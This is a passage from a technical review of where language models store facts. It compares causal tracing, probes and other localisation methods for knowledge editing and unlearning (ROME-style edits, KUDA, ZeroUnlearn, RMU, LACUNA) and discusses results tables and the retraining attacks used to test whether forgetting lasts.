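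LGA's largest gain over causal tracing was on WikiBio in Gemma, where accuracy on the edited prompts rose from 68.2% to 81.2%. But causal tracing scored better overall than LGA with one of the three editing methods on WikiBio in GPT-2 XL. SaLEM, an older method that uses only the new answer's gradient, was slightly better than LGA on WikiRecent in GPT-2 XL with all three editing methods, and much better on a set of free-form texts in Gemma, at 47.2% against 36.4%. LGA's clearest advantage is speed. It took between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the time needed to try every layer, while causal tracing was sometimes no faster than trying them all.

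Layers chosen by causal tracing also beat the random layers in every model. This is compatible with the 2023 result, which concerns a different use of tracing. Datta and colleagues averaged the tracing effects over a sample of facts to choose one layer for all of them, whereas Hase and colleagues showed that a fact's own tracing effect doesn't predict how well an edit to that fact will work. An average can still identify a generally suitable region, even if only by excluding the last layers. The comparison with random layers is also weak evidence, because with three draws a single unsuitable layer can lower the mean considerably.

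The two studies mostly agree. If each fact had to be edited where it is stored, a single fixed layer would fail for facts stored elsewhere, and golden layers could not exist. Datta and colleagues differ in taking their results as a sign that the knowledge relevant to editing is unevenly distributed across layers. But they also conclude that golden layers depend on the model and hardly at all on the data. Because a golden layer suits almost every fact, it doesn't show where any particular fact is stored. It is better understood as a property of the model, the editing method and the chosen measure of success.

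### Is a successful edit evidence of location?

A good edit shows that a layer can hold an association, but not that it held the original one. In the toy model, the layer 2 edit generalises and is specific, yet it leaves the original link in layer 1 intact. A precise edit therefore gives Meng and colleagues' account of storage less support than they had hoped.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes an example of this problem in a trained model, though it concerns truthfulness and attention heads rather than facts and MLPs. Earlier work had used linear probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a model derived from LLaMA. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of these heads made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative.

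At first, the evidence for these heads looked strong. Wang and Veitch applied the same kind of edit to 16 random heads, repeated this with 16 different selections, and found that the probe-selected heads worked much better. However, the fixed vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so heads with poor probe accuracy may have received poor edits. To give every location a fair chance, the researchers trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. It changes the residual stream by

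$$\langle \mathbf{a}, \mathbf{o}\rangle\, W\mathbf{b}$$

where $\mathbf{o}$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer and $W$ is the matrix that writes them to the residual stream. Training chooses $\mathbf{a}$, which sets the strength of the edit for each input, and $\mathbf{b}$, which sets its direction and may be non-zero only for the selected heads. The training data consisted of pairs of true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA.

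With trained edits, the probe-selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices in every layer. Random sets of 16 heads were often just as good, so this result is weak evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. The researchers then trained edits for 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of them matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. If that rate held for the whole model, about 200 heads would match full fine-tuning, although a sample of 24 leaves a wide margin of error.

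In a single-head edit, only $\mathbf{b}$ was limited to the selected head, while $\mathbf{a}$ could read all 32 heads in the layer, so information from the other heads could affect when the edit took effect. This weakens the claim that one head suffices, but it applies equally to random and probe-selected heads, so it doesn't restore the difference between them. Truthfulness is also a general tendency that edits in many parts of a model could plausibly change, whereas an edit to one fact has to single out one subject.

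Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit on its own provides little or no evidence of where a fact is stored, because edits almost anywhere may succeed equally well. Their experiment also shows that a comparison between locations can reflect the editing method. The probe-selected heads looked special only when the edits elsewhere were poor. The same could be true of golden layers, since the exhaustive search that identified them used only R-ROME. A layer that scored badly may be a bad place to edit, or R-ROME's way of choosing a key and a value may just work badly there.

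## Which layers should be changed so that forgotten facts stay forgotten?

Editing almost any layer can make a model give a new answer straight away. Forgetting is harder to achieve because the old fact must also stay gone when someone rephrases the question or retrains the model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that the choice of layers matters a great deal for lasting forgetting, and that causal tracing tends to identify the wrong ones.

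### Lookup or extraction

In the toy model, we could train the attention head in layer 3 to stop copying "German" to the final token. The model would fail on the prompt we trained it on, but the vector at the name would still contain "German", and a differently worded question might reach it through another head. A little retraining could also repair the head. If we change neuron A in layer 1 instead, "German" never enters the vector, however the question is worded.

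Guo and colleagues expect "output tracing" methods, their term for methods such as causal tracing and attribution patching, to favour extraction components like the head in layer 3. They recommend training the fact lookup MLPs instead. For facts about athletes, they used probes to locate these MLPs in the following layers.

| Model | Layers in the model | Lookup layers for sports facts |
|---|---|---|
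| Gemma-7B | 28 | 2 to 7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 2 to 8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 2 to 8 |

These layers are all in roughly the first quarter of the model, which agrees with Hochman and colleagues' finding that lookup ends early. For CounterFact, the researchers used path patching and kept the MLPs that, through the extraction components, changed the logit difference by more than 0.02.

Both procedures require judgement, in deciding where a rise in probe accuracy begins and ends and in choosing a threshold for path patching. The researchers also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the models represented an athlete's sport. They left these heads out because the heads might have other functions, such as joining the parts of a name, and because earlier studies had attributed most of the lookup to MLPs.

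As expected, attribution patching gave its highest scores to later MLPs in all three models, on both datasets. Causal tracing also gave its highest scores to later MLPs in Gemma-7B, but it highlighted some of the early lookup MLPs in Gemma-2-9B. For 16 CounterFact facts, the appendix lists how much of each mechanism the two methods selected.

| Method | Extraction heads | Extraction MLPs | Lookup MLPs |
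|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 50% | 60% | 9% |
| Causal tracing | 30% | 30% | 36% |

Causal tracing selected a slightly larger share of the lookup MLPs than of the extraction components. The weight counts behind these percentages match the dimensions of Gemma-2-9B, so the percentages probably describe that model, which fits the hypothesis least well. The researchers also trained a mask that switched off about 6 million weights within each selection. With causal tracing, the mask covered 0.15% of the extraction MLPs, 0.13% of the lookup MLPs and 0.11% of the extraction heads. In this model, a preference for extraction is therefore a weak explanation for why edits based on causal tracing might be fragile.

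### The same training in different places

To compare the selections, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned each model several times, varying only which components they trained. The loss combined three goals: producing a new answer for the forget set, keeping the other facts, and predicting ordinary text. The lookup, output tracing and random selections contained the same number of weights, while two further baselines, all MLPs and the whole model, contained more.

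In one task, the researchers tried to make the model forget that basketball players play basketball by penalising the right answer without supplying a new one. They then asked the same questions in multiple-choice form, with football, baseball, basketball and golf as the options. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Components trained | Forget set, usual prompt | Forget set, multiple choice | MMLU |
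|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

The problem is clearest with attribution patching, where the model never gave the right answer to the usual prompt but answered more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training the lookup MLPs avoided this, but training the whole model largely avoided it too. Lookup differs from causal tracing by 74 percentage points, but from no localisation by less than 9. Most of the apparent benefit of choosing the lookup layers therefore comes from comparing them with output tracing methods, which did poorly.

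Training randomly chosen components had hardly made the model forget anything, even on the usual prompt, so it is not a useful baseline here. It may have failed because of an unsuitable learning rate. The researchers tuned rates only for lookup, causal tracing and whole-model training, and reused the causal tracing rate for the random components.

A model could also score well on this task without losing any information about individual players. Every athlete in the forget set has the same right answer, so the model could do so by never choosing "basketball". Two of the scores are below the 25% that guessing would give.

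Editing individual athletes is a better test because the new answers differ from athlete to athlete. The researchers trained the model to assign each of 16 or 64 athletes one of the two wrong sports. On multiple-choice questions, the model gave the new sport more often after lookup training than after the alternatives in the main comparison, by more than 40%. When the researchers changed every player of one sport to golf, most choices of what to train worked about equally well.

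Lookup training also gave the best results on CounterFact, both on multiple-choice questions and on paraphrases, with one exception: training random components did better on paraphrases when the researchers edited 64 facts in four batches of 16. In separate experiments that used weight masks to control the exact size of each edit, there were no significant differences on CounterFact paraphrases.

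### What retraining brought back

Guo and colleagues applied Deeb and Roger's retraining test to the edited athletes, retraining the model on half of them and testing it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs.

This is the main evidence that lookup edits last, but it comes from a narrow comparison. The main results compare lookup only with causal tracing and whole-model training. The appendix includes all the baselines, and the researchers call four of them "competitive" with lookup on this test: the whole model, all MLPs, random components and random MLPs. The random MLP selection contained as many MLPs as the lookup selection. If random MLPs resist retraining almost as well, the test shows that causal tracing's selection was poor, but gives little reason to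 think the lookup layers are special. The stronger evidence for those layers comes from the multiple-choice questions, where lookup beat every alternative.

If the 20% figure is an accuracy, it is below the 33% that a model would get by guessing among three sports, probably because the model often still gave the false sport it had learned during editing. The test may then partly measure how firmly an edit installs a new answer, not only how completely it removes the old one. The sample is also small, since half of a 16-athlete set is only eight athletes, although the published figure averages over two set sizes and three models.

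Retraining did not reveal a clear difference between the methods on the other tasks. When all the forgotten athletes played the same sport, every edited model recovered completely, because retraining on half the basketball players teaches a model to answer "basketball" for the rest. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the attack was too weak for those facts. The difference between 63% and 20% was therefore seen on only one relation, the sport an athlete plays.

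### What the early layers still contain

Probes gave more direct evidence about the old answers. The researchers trained them on athletes whose sports the model was supposed to keep, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by output tracing, probes in some early layers still identified the true sport almost every time. Probes identified the true sport least often after lookup edits, and they also picked up the new sport in earlier layers and more consistently.

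Part of this difference follows from the order of the layers. A change in layer 20 cannot affect the activations in layer 5, so a method that trains only late layers leaves the early activations unchanged. The probe result is still relevant, since an attacker with access to the model could read those activations. But it doesn't independently confirm that the researchers found the right lookup layers, because training any sufficiently early layers could disturb the probes. In Gemma-2-9B, training random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model was again competitive with training the lookup layers.

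In another attack, the researchers optimised a "soft prompt", a set of artificial embeddings added to the end of the question, to bring back the true answers. It recovered little in most settings. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on the edited athletes, where it recovered more than 60% after output tracing and less than 40% after training lookup MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model.

Guo and colleagues present their results as qualifying Hase and colleagues' finding that localisation doesn't help with editing. But on the earlier study's main measure, installing a new answer, all the selections do about equally well. They differ only when the question is asked in another form or someone tries to recover the fact.

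### Choosing layers by the causal effect of their MLPs

More recent unlearning methods still use causal tracing, but with extra rules for interpreting it. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace MLPs and attention separately in *KUDA*. They average the effect of restoring each component over all tokens and look for layers where the MLP has a large effect. They argue that MLPs store knowledge, while attention mainly combines information from the context, which a model needs for almost everything it does.

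KUDA chooses four adjacent layers to change rather than simply taking the layers with the largest effects. It lists the ten layers with the highest MLP scores in order of depth and places a four-layer window around the sixth. If at least three of the four layers in the window are on the list, it accepts the window. Otherwise it tries again with the next deeper layer on the list. For example, if the top ten were layers 2 to 11, the sixth would be layer 7 and the window would cover layers 6 to 9.

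Layers 6 to 9 are the ones KUDA selected in the researchers' comparison of different locations.

| Layers trained | Why they were tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 | KUDA's choice | Good forgetting with little damage |
| 3 to 6 | Highest MLP effects | Poor forgetting and severe damage |
| 12 to 15 | Middle of the model | Poor forgetting |
| 14 to 20 | High attention effects | Worse balance of forgetting and damage |
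| 21 to 24 | Late layers | Poor forgetting |

MLP effects were a better guide than attention effects to which layers to change, but the layers with the strongest MLP effects, 3 to 6, were not the best ones to change. The researchers suggest that these layers handle general features of language that almost every task needs. Layers 10 to 12 can also have high MLP scores, but the researchers warn against training them because doing so severely damaged the model's other abilities.

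The KUDA paper reports that selections within layers 4 to 9 consistently worked well. Moving a four-layer window from layers 4–7 to layers 3–6 would therefore turn a good choice into a poor one, even though three of the layers stay the same. Where the facts are stored doesn't easily explain this, but KUDA's design offers another explanation. The method computes its loss at the output of the last selected layer, so moving the window changes both which weights it trains and where it is meant to disturb the activations.

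The loss compares the vector $\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}$ at that layer with the vector $\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}$ that the original model produces for the same text:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(1-\cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}},\mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}))\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method forgets. With $\beta = 1$, the loss falls from 1.39 when the two vectors point the same way to 0.63 when they are perpendicular. A second loss keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. KUDA changes only the last MLP matrix in the selected layers and removes the parts of each update that would strongly affect inputs from the retain set.

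### How much the layers contribute to KUDA's results

The closest competitor is RMU, which also disturbs activations. Fang and colleagues tested both methods on the WMDP questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The figures are percent accuracy, where about 25% is ideal for biology and higher is better for MMLU.

| Model | Questions | Original | RMU | KUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Biology | 63.8 | 29.2 | 29.9 |
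| | MMLU | 58.1 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 59.6 | 30.0 | 29.2 |
| | MMLU | 63.3 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Biology | 74.2 | 36.5 | 28.4 |
| | MMLU | 73.0 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The methods are almost equal on Zephyr, and KUDA has a clear lead on Qwen3, but this lead is weak evidence about layer selection. Both methods trained the same four layers in the running-time comparison. If the main experiments did the same, the difference must come from the losses and the filtering of updates. An ablation on a harder version of WMDP supports this explanation. Replacing the filter with an ordinary weighting of the two losses, without changing the layers, lowered MMLU accuracy from 55.5% to 52.5%.

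A further experiment tested which components to train within the selected layers. When the researchers also trained the attention matrices that determine what information each head passes on, MMLU accuracy on Zephyr fell from 57.1% to 33.1%, and biology accuracy rose from 29.9% to 41.4%. On Llama and Qwen3, forgetting improved slightly, but MMLU fell by 9 and 23 points respectively. These results are good evidence for leaving attention alone in KUDA, but weaker evidence that attention stores none of the knowledge, because damaging a model's use of context could produce the same losses.

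Causal tracing took about two to three hours per model, so the researchers ran it once on 1,000 general facts and reused the layers for every forget set. They justify this by showing that MLP effects are distributed similarly across layers for general facts, Harry Potter and BBC news. Reusing the layers saves computing time, but it also means that the scores depend more on the model than on the knowledge to be removed, much like the "golden layers" for editing.

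We also don't know whether facts removed with KUDA stay forgotten. Fang and colleagues tested it against three attacks: detecting whether a text was in the training data, emphasising keywords in the prompt, and storing the weights at lower precision. KUDA resisted the keyword prompts better than RMU, and lower precision brought back little. None of the attacks retrained the model. RMU failed Deeb and Roger's retraining test, so KUDA needs the same test.

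### When the traced layers do too much damage

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, also used causal tracing but chose to edit layers away from its peak. They traced MLPs in Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B with 1,000 prompts. In both Llama models, the largest effects at the subject's last token were in the early layers, within about layers 0 to 10 for Llama 3.2. Editing these layers substantially harmed the models' general abilities, so the researchers instead chose the middle layers, where the effect at the last token of the whole prompt was largest. They illustrate the result with layer 16 of Llama 3.2.

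Under the three-stage account, ZeroUnlearn's choice of layers is close to the opposite of what Guo and colleagues recommend, because it targets attribute extraction instead of fact lookup. ZeroUnlearn picks its layers by their effect at one token but computes its keys at another, the subject's last token. The edit therefore changes what a middle-layer MLP adds to the subject's vector, which may already contain the fact.

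The update for small forget sets multiplies the last MLP matrix $W$ by another matrix:

$$\tilde W = P\tilde D W, \qquad P = I - VV^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ span the MLP's original outputs for the forgotten facts. Multiplying by $P$ removes those directions, so the new outputs are perpendicular to all the old ones. The method then sets $\tilde D$ to bring the outputs for the forgotten facts close to a neutral target, such as an end-of-text signal, while changing the outputs for a sample of general text as little as possible.

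If we apply this to layer 1 of the toy model to forget Merkel's mother tongue, $P$ sets the "German" entry of the layer's output to zero. This removes Merkel's fact, but the layer can no longer write "German" for anyone else, including Helmut Kohl. A real layer has thousands of directions, so removing the directions of 50 facts leaves most of the others untouched, but facts that share an output direction will still be damaged together. The update affects only what the edited layer adds, so it does not remove "German" if an earlier layer has already added it.

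For larger forget sets, Lin and colleagues use a related version that finds a correction to add to $W$ by gradient descent. They tested it on 1,000 facts in Llama 3.2. The first two rows show the average probability of the old answer, and the third shows accuracy on related facts that the model should keep, all as percentages.

| Measure | CounterFact, before | CounterFact, after | ZSRE, before | ZSRE, after |
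|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 22.1 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 25.3 |
| Paraphrase | 19.6 | 5.1 | 33.4 | 25.2 |
| Related facts | 20.6 | 12.4 | 29.6 | 25.3 |

On CounterFact, the old answers almost disappeared, but accuracy on related facts fell by about two fifths. On ZSRE, three quarters of the original probability remained. The starting values were low, so many of these facts were not firmly in the model to begin with. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only slightly after the CounterFact edits, from 12.88 to 13.05.

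The researchers also plotted the edited MLP's outputs and found that they formed a cluster far from the original ones, which they interpret as removal of the sensitive information. In the small-set version, the formula almost guarantees this separation. The separation doesn't show that the information is absent from the residual stream. The main experiments do not include retraining, so they don't show whether a middle layer is a good place for lasting removal or only a convenient place to override the answer.

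### Why the studies disagree about early layers

Guo and colleagues trained MLPs from layer 2 onwards with no visible loss on MMLU relative to the alternatives. But Fang and colleagues found that changing layers 3 to 6 was harmful, and Lin and colleagues moved to the middle of the model to avoid similar damage. All three tested Llama models of about 8 billion parameters, so the model family can't fully explain the disagreement.

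The methods and targets differ in ways that could matter more. The lookup study targeted a few dozen facts, or one sport, and its training loss included both facts to keep and general text. ZeroUnlearn has no set of facts to keep and changes a whole matrix in one calculation, with only a sample of general text to protect other knowledge. KUDA has a retain set, but it removes a large field of knowledge and pushes whole activations away from their original direction. Early activations feed every later layer, so pushing them this way could do much more damage than making a small correction to a few facts. A layer that is safe to change with one method may therefore be unsafe with another.

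### RMU and the difference between models

RMU does not try to find where knowledge is stored. It picks a layer, takes that layer's activation $\mathbf{h}$, and trains the model to minimise

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{h}(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{h}(x_{\text{retain}}) - \mathbf{h}_{\text{orig}}(x_{\text{retain}})\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction, $c$ sets its length and $\alpha$ is the weight on preserving other activations. On dangerous text, the later layers receive a vector that has little to do with the question. Their weights can stay exactly as they were, which may be why retraining recovers so much. Since RMU can train the same early layers as KUDA, working at a suitable depth is clearly not enough to make forgetting last.

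Fang and colleagues criticise RMU because its choice of parameters "relies on empirical search" rather than on where the model stores knowledge. That description is accurate, but it also partly fits KUDA, which starts at the sixth layer on the list because the researchers had observed that the shallowest high-scoring layers worked badly. An empirical search at least measures what the developer cares about, but the result may not carry over to another model.

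Results on four models suggest this is a real problem. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested RMU against an adaptive version and their own variant, which compares activation directions and learns $\alpha$ during training. Their score multiplies forgetting by retained ability, both corrected for guessing, so the best possible result on WMDP is 1 and the worst is 0.

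| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | New variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The new variant was best on Mistral but scored zero on Llama, while adaptive RMU had its best result on Llama and scored zero on Mistral. A zero most likely means that the model's general ability fell to the level of guessing. The two models are similar in size and have the same basic architecture, so a method that works on one model may not work on another, even a similar one.

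A method's settings may matter as much as the model. RMU had no net benefit on Llama 3.1 8B here, but it worked well on the same model in the KUDA experiments, where the same formula gives a rise from about 0.35 to 0.43. The differences between model families in the table could therefore partly reflect how well each method's settings suited each model.

The best layers may also depend on what the model should forget. Atil and colleagues found that an objective like RMU's lowered toxic output by only 2% to 3%, while a method that acts on nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model, lowered it by 6% to 24%. They trained a probe at each of the nine layers to separate toxic from harmless text, which gave a direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ for each layer. They then trained the model to minimise $\sum_i (\mathbf{h}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_i)^2$ on toxic text, to keep its activations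 $\mathbf{h}_i$ from pointing along these directions.

They used separate directions because most pairs of probes from different layers in Llama had a cosine similarity below 0.5, especially in early layers. This low similarity is only suggestive, because probes can point in different directions and still classify the same texts correctly. Toxicity is also a tendency in how a model writes, with no single subject to look up, so there may be no early stage at which an edit could keep it out of the residual stream.

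## Do localisation methods find the right weights when the answer is known?

Nobody knows where an ordinary language model stores a given fact, so almost none of the studies above could check whether their locations were correct. They chose layers using various scores and judged the choice by how well the edit or unlearning run worked. To test whether a score locates facts, researchers have to put a fact in a known place first and then see whether the score identifies that place.

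### Why one score cannot check another

Suppose knowledge density and causal tracing both rank layer 6 of a model first. Their agreement doesn't show that layer 6 stores the knowledge, because both scores can also be high for layers that merely pass an answer on. If they rank different layers first, at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) calls it circular to validate a localisation method against locations supplied by another score.

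*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) partly avoids the problem with a benchmark of hundreds of "concept vectors", parameter vectors that each seem to encode one concrete concept, in two open models. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running, whereas deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge. This is evidence that the vectors matter, so the benchmark doesn't depend on the localisation score alone. But the deletions don't rule out that a model also holds the concept elsewhere, and the benchmark wouldn't measure changes that an unlearning method made there.

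Researchers can instead pick the weights before the model learns the fact and let only those weights change. Deeb and Roger did this coarsely by training invented birthdays into half of a model's layers. In later tests, researchers picked individual neurons or weights.

### Writing sentences into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, started with 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The four models had been trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, picked 0.1% or 1% of the MLP value vectors at random from all layers, and trained only those until the model could reproduce the sentence. They then tested whether each localisation method could identify the neurons whose vectors had been trained, using it to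 select a fixed percentage of neurons in every layer.

A second test used text the models had memorised during pretraining, such as famous quotations, licence terms and addresses. The researchers switched off the neurons that a method had selected for one passage, then measured how much of that passage and of the other memorised passages the model could still reproduce.

They compared five methods. One scores each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the length of its value vector. Another is integrated gradients. A third, Zero-Out, switches off each neuron in turn and records the rise in the loss. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks and search for a small set of neurons that together are enough to reproduce the passage. The table shows the results for Pythia 6.9B in percent. For the first two columns, each method selected as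 many neurons as the researchers had trained, and for the last two, the researchers switched off 0.5% of the neurons in each layer.

| Method | Found, 0.1% trained | Found, 1% trained | Accuracy lost, target passage | Accuracy lost, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 46.4 | 36.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.5 | 39.9 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 | 12.8 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
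| Activations | 34.0 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All the methods did far better than chance, so activations and gradients contain information about where a model learned something. But the methods also missed at least half of the trained neurons. In GPT-2 XL, when 0.1% of neurons were trained, integrated gradients found only 13.8% of them. Zero-Out, which measures each neuron's effect exactly, found 14.3%, so the approximation in integrated gradients can't be the main problem there. Hard Concrete found 47.5%, probably because it evaluates neurons in combination, as Chang and colleagues suggest.

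Some of the misses may not be errors, because a neuron that the researchers trained doesn't necessarily contribute to the recitation, especially if they trained more neurons than the sentence needed. This would explain why most methods found a larger share of the trained neurons when the researchers trained only 0.1% of neurons, even though a random guess is then ten times less likely to be right.

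In the deletion test, the methods that erased the target most thoroughly also did the most damage to other passages. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one mailing address often left the model unable to reproduce other addresses. Either Hard Concrete selects neurons that have little to do with the target, or the model uses the same neurons for several related passages. The insertion test can't distinguish between these explanations because each copy of the model learned only one new sentence.

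Chang and colleagues also compared switching off neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL with switching off the same number spread over 47 layers. Spreading the deletions erased more of the target passage than concentrating them in any single layer except layer 1, where the deletions also badly damaged the other passages. The researchers infer that the model distributes each passage over many layers. But a passage contains dozens of tokens, so each token could depend on one layer while the passage as a whole depends on many.

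Neither test required a method to find the right layer, because every method had to select the same share of neurons in each layer. In the insertion test, recall was lower overall when methods could select neurons from anywhere in the model. Scores that rank neurons well within a layer may therefore be less comparable between layers, and scoring layers depends on that comparison.

### Unlearning in the right place and in the wrong one

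Finding the right weights helps unlearning only if training those weights works better than training others. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested this on LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and made a tenth of it the forget set.

The researchers first used three existing methods to choose value vectors: activations, MemFlex, which compares forget and retain gradients, and WAGLE, which scores a weight higher for its effect on forgetting and lower for interfering with what the model should keep. Each method selected about 10% of the value vectors, and the researchers unlearned by training only those. In both models, randomly chosen vectors gave a better balance of forgetting and retention than vectors chosen by any of the three methods. MemFlex and WAGLE normally select other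 units, so converting them to value vectors may have put them at a disadvantage. But WAGLE in its original form didn't beat a random choice of weights either.

This could simply mean that the three methods pick the wrong weights. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues fixed the location themselves.

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, which gave them a reference model that had never seen the forget set.
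2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They picked another 10% at random from the remaining vectors.
4. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same model, training only the correct vectors in one run and only the wrong ones in the other.

Unlearning methods differ in how much other knowledge they lose as they forget more, so comparing them at a single point on this trade-off can mislead. The researchers therefore mixed the model's weights from before and after unlearning in 21 proportions and measured forgetting and retention at each. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, averaged over five runs, where higher is better.

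| Unlearning method | LLaMA, wrong | LLaMA, correct | OLMo, wrong | OLMo, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

WGA pushes down the probability of the forget set, concentrating on tokens the model is sure of, and DPO trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know". The largest difference was 0.007, less than the typical variation between runs. Results were just as mixed on a second measure, how much the model has forgotten by the time it has lost 5% of its general usefulness. Over both measures, the correct vectors did better in 9 of 16 comparisons and the wrong ones in 7, and none of the differences was close to statistical significance. Five runs could miss a small advantage, but they would probably have revealed one large enough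 to justify searching for the right location.

Lee and colleagues then considered whether these losses were too indirect to benefit from a good location, since they all let training change the selected weights in many ways. They replaced the losses with a more direct target, matching each layer's MLP output to the reference model's as closely as possible. The wrong vectors could reproduce the reference outputs about as well as the correct ones.

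In the toy model, a second neuron in layer 1 that cancels "German" for Merkel would have the same effect. The layer's output would match that of a model that never learned the fact, although neuron A would still hold the link. Lee and colleagues did not retrain their models, so their results don't show whether changing weights in the wrong location makes a model forget as permanently as changing those in the right one.

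### LACUNA's scattered weights

LACUNA tests unlearning on knowledge whose location in the weights is known, and also attacks the model after unlearning. Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 profiles of synthetic people, with details such as email addresses and driver's licence numbers, into six groups. They assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. The eligible weights include those in attention and MLPs, but not those in the embeddings, the normalisation layers or the last two layers.

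They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on about 3.4 billion tokens of text and questions about the profiles, mixed with 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text. Text about a person in group 3 could update only group 3's weights, while ordinary text could update all the weights. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorise enough to be useful. Even at 5%, they learned fewer details than models that could use all their weights.

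Three groups make up the forget set and three the retain set, so the correct location for unlearning is 15% of the eligible weights. To measure localisation precision, the researchers score how much each weight changed during unlearning and ask how well the scores separate the correct weights from the rest:

$$\text{precision} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}})$$

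Here $s_{\text{in}}$ is the score of a randomly drawn weight in the forget groups, and $s_{\text{out}}$ is the score of a randomly drawn weight outside them. Suppose two weights in the forget groups changed by 0.9 and 0.3, and three outside them changed by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The weight in the forget groups changed more in five of the six possible pairs, so the precision is 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1, and changes unrelated to the location give 0.5.

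They scored each weight by the size of its change, by whether unlearning moved it back toward its value before the model learned the profiles, and by how its change differed from the change in a control model. For every method, they reported whichever score gave the highest precision.

They tested three unlearning methods. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, can change any weight. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and MEMIT and protects other knowledge from its edits. MemFlex trains only selected modules. A fourth method, OracleGrad, runs ordinary Gradient Difference but updates only the correct 15%. The table shows the results for the 1B model. Its last four columns give the percentage of forget-set answer tokens that the model still got right.

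| Method | Precision | Email | Phone | Birth city | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 39.4 | 56.6 | 64.9 |
| MemFlex | 0.500–0.501 | 36.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515–0.516 | 17.7 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| OracleGrad | 0.913–0.915 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

For email addresses, SimNPO had a precision of 0.515 and OracleGrad 0.915. OracleGrad can change only the correct weights, so its high score just confirms that it worked as designed. The score is still below 1. If it is based on the size of the changes, the shortfall implies that about 17% of the correct weights didn't change measurably, perhaps because the updates were so small that they were lost in rounding.

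For email addresses, forgetting improves as precision rises, except that AlphaEdit and MemFlex have the same precision but differ widely in forgetting. The pattern doesn't hold in the other columns. MemFlex did at least as well as OracleGrad at forgetting licence numbers and birth cities, although MemFlex's precision was at chance, and both MemFlex and SimNPO did better than OracleGrad on phone numbers.

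OracleGrad's advantage is clearer in what it preserved. It kept every correct token of the retain set ranked first for all four fields in both models. MemFlex did so for most of these tokens, but in the email address and phone number tests, the probability of the full retain-set answers fell below 2%. SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the field, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

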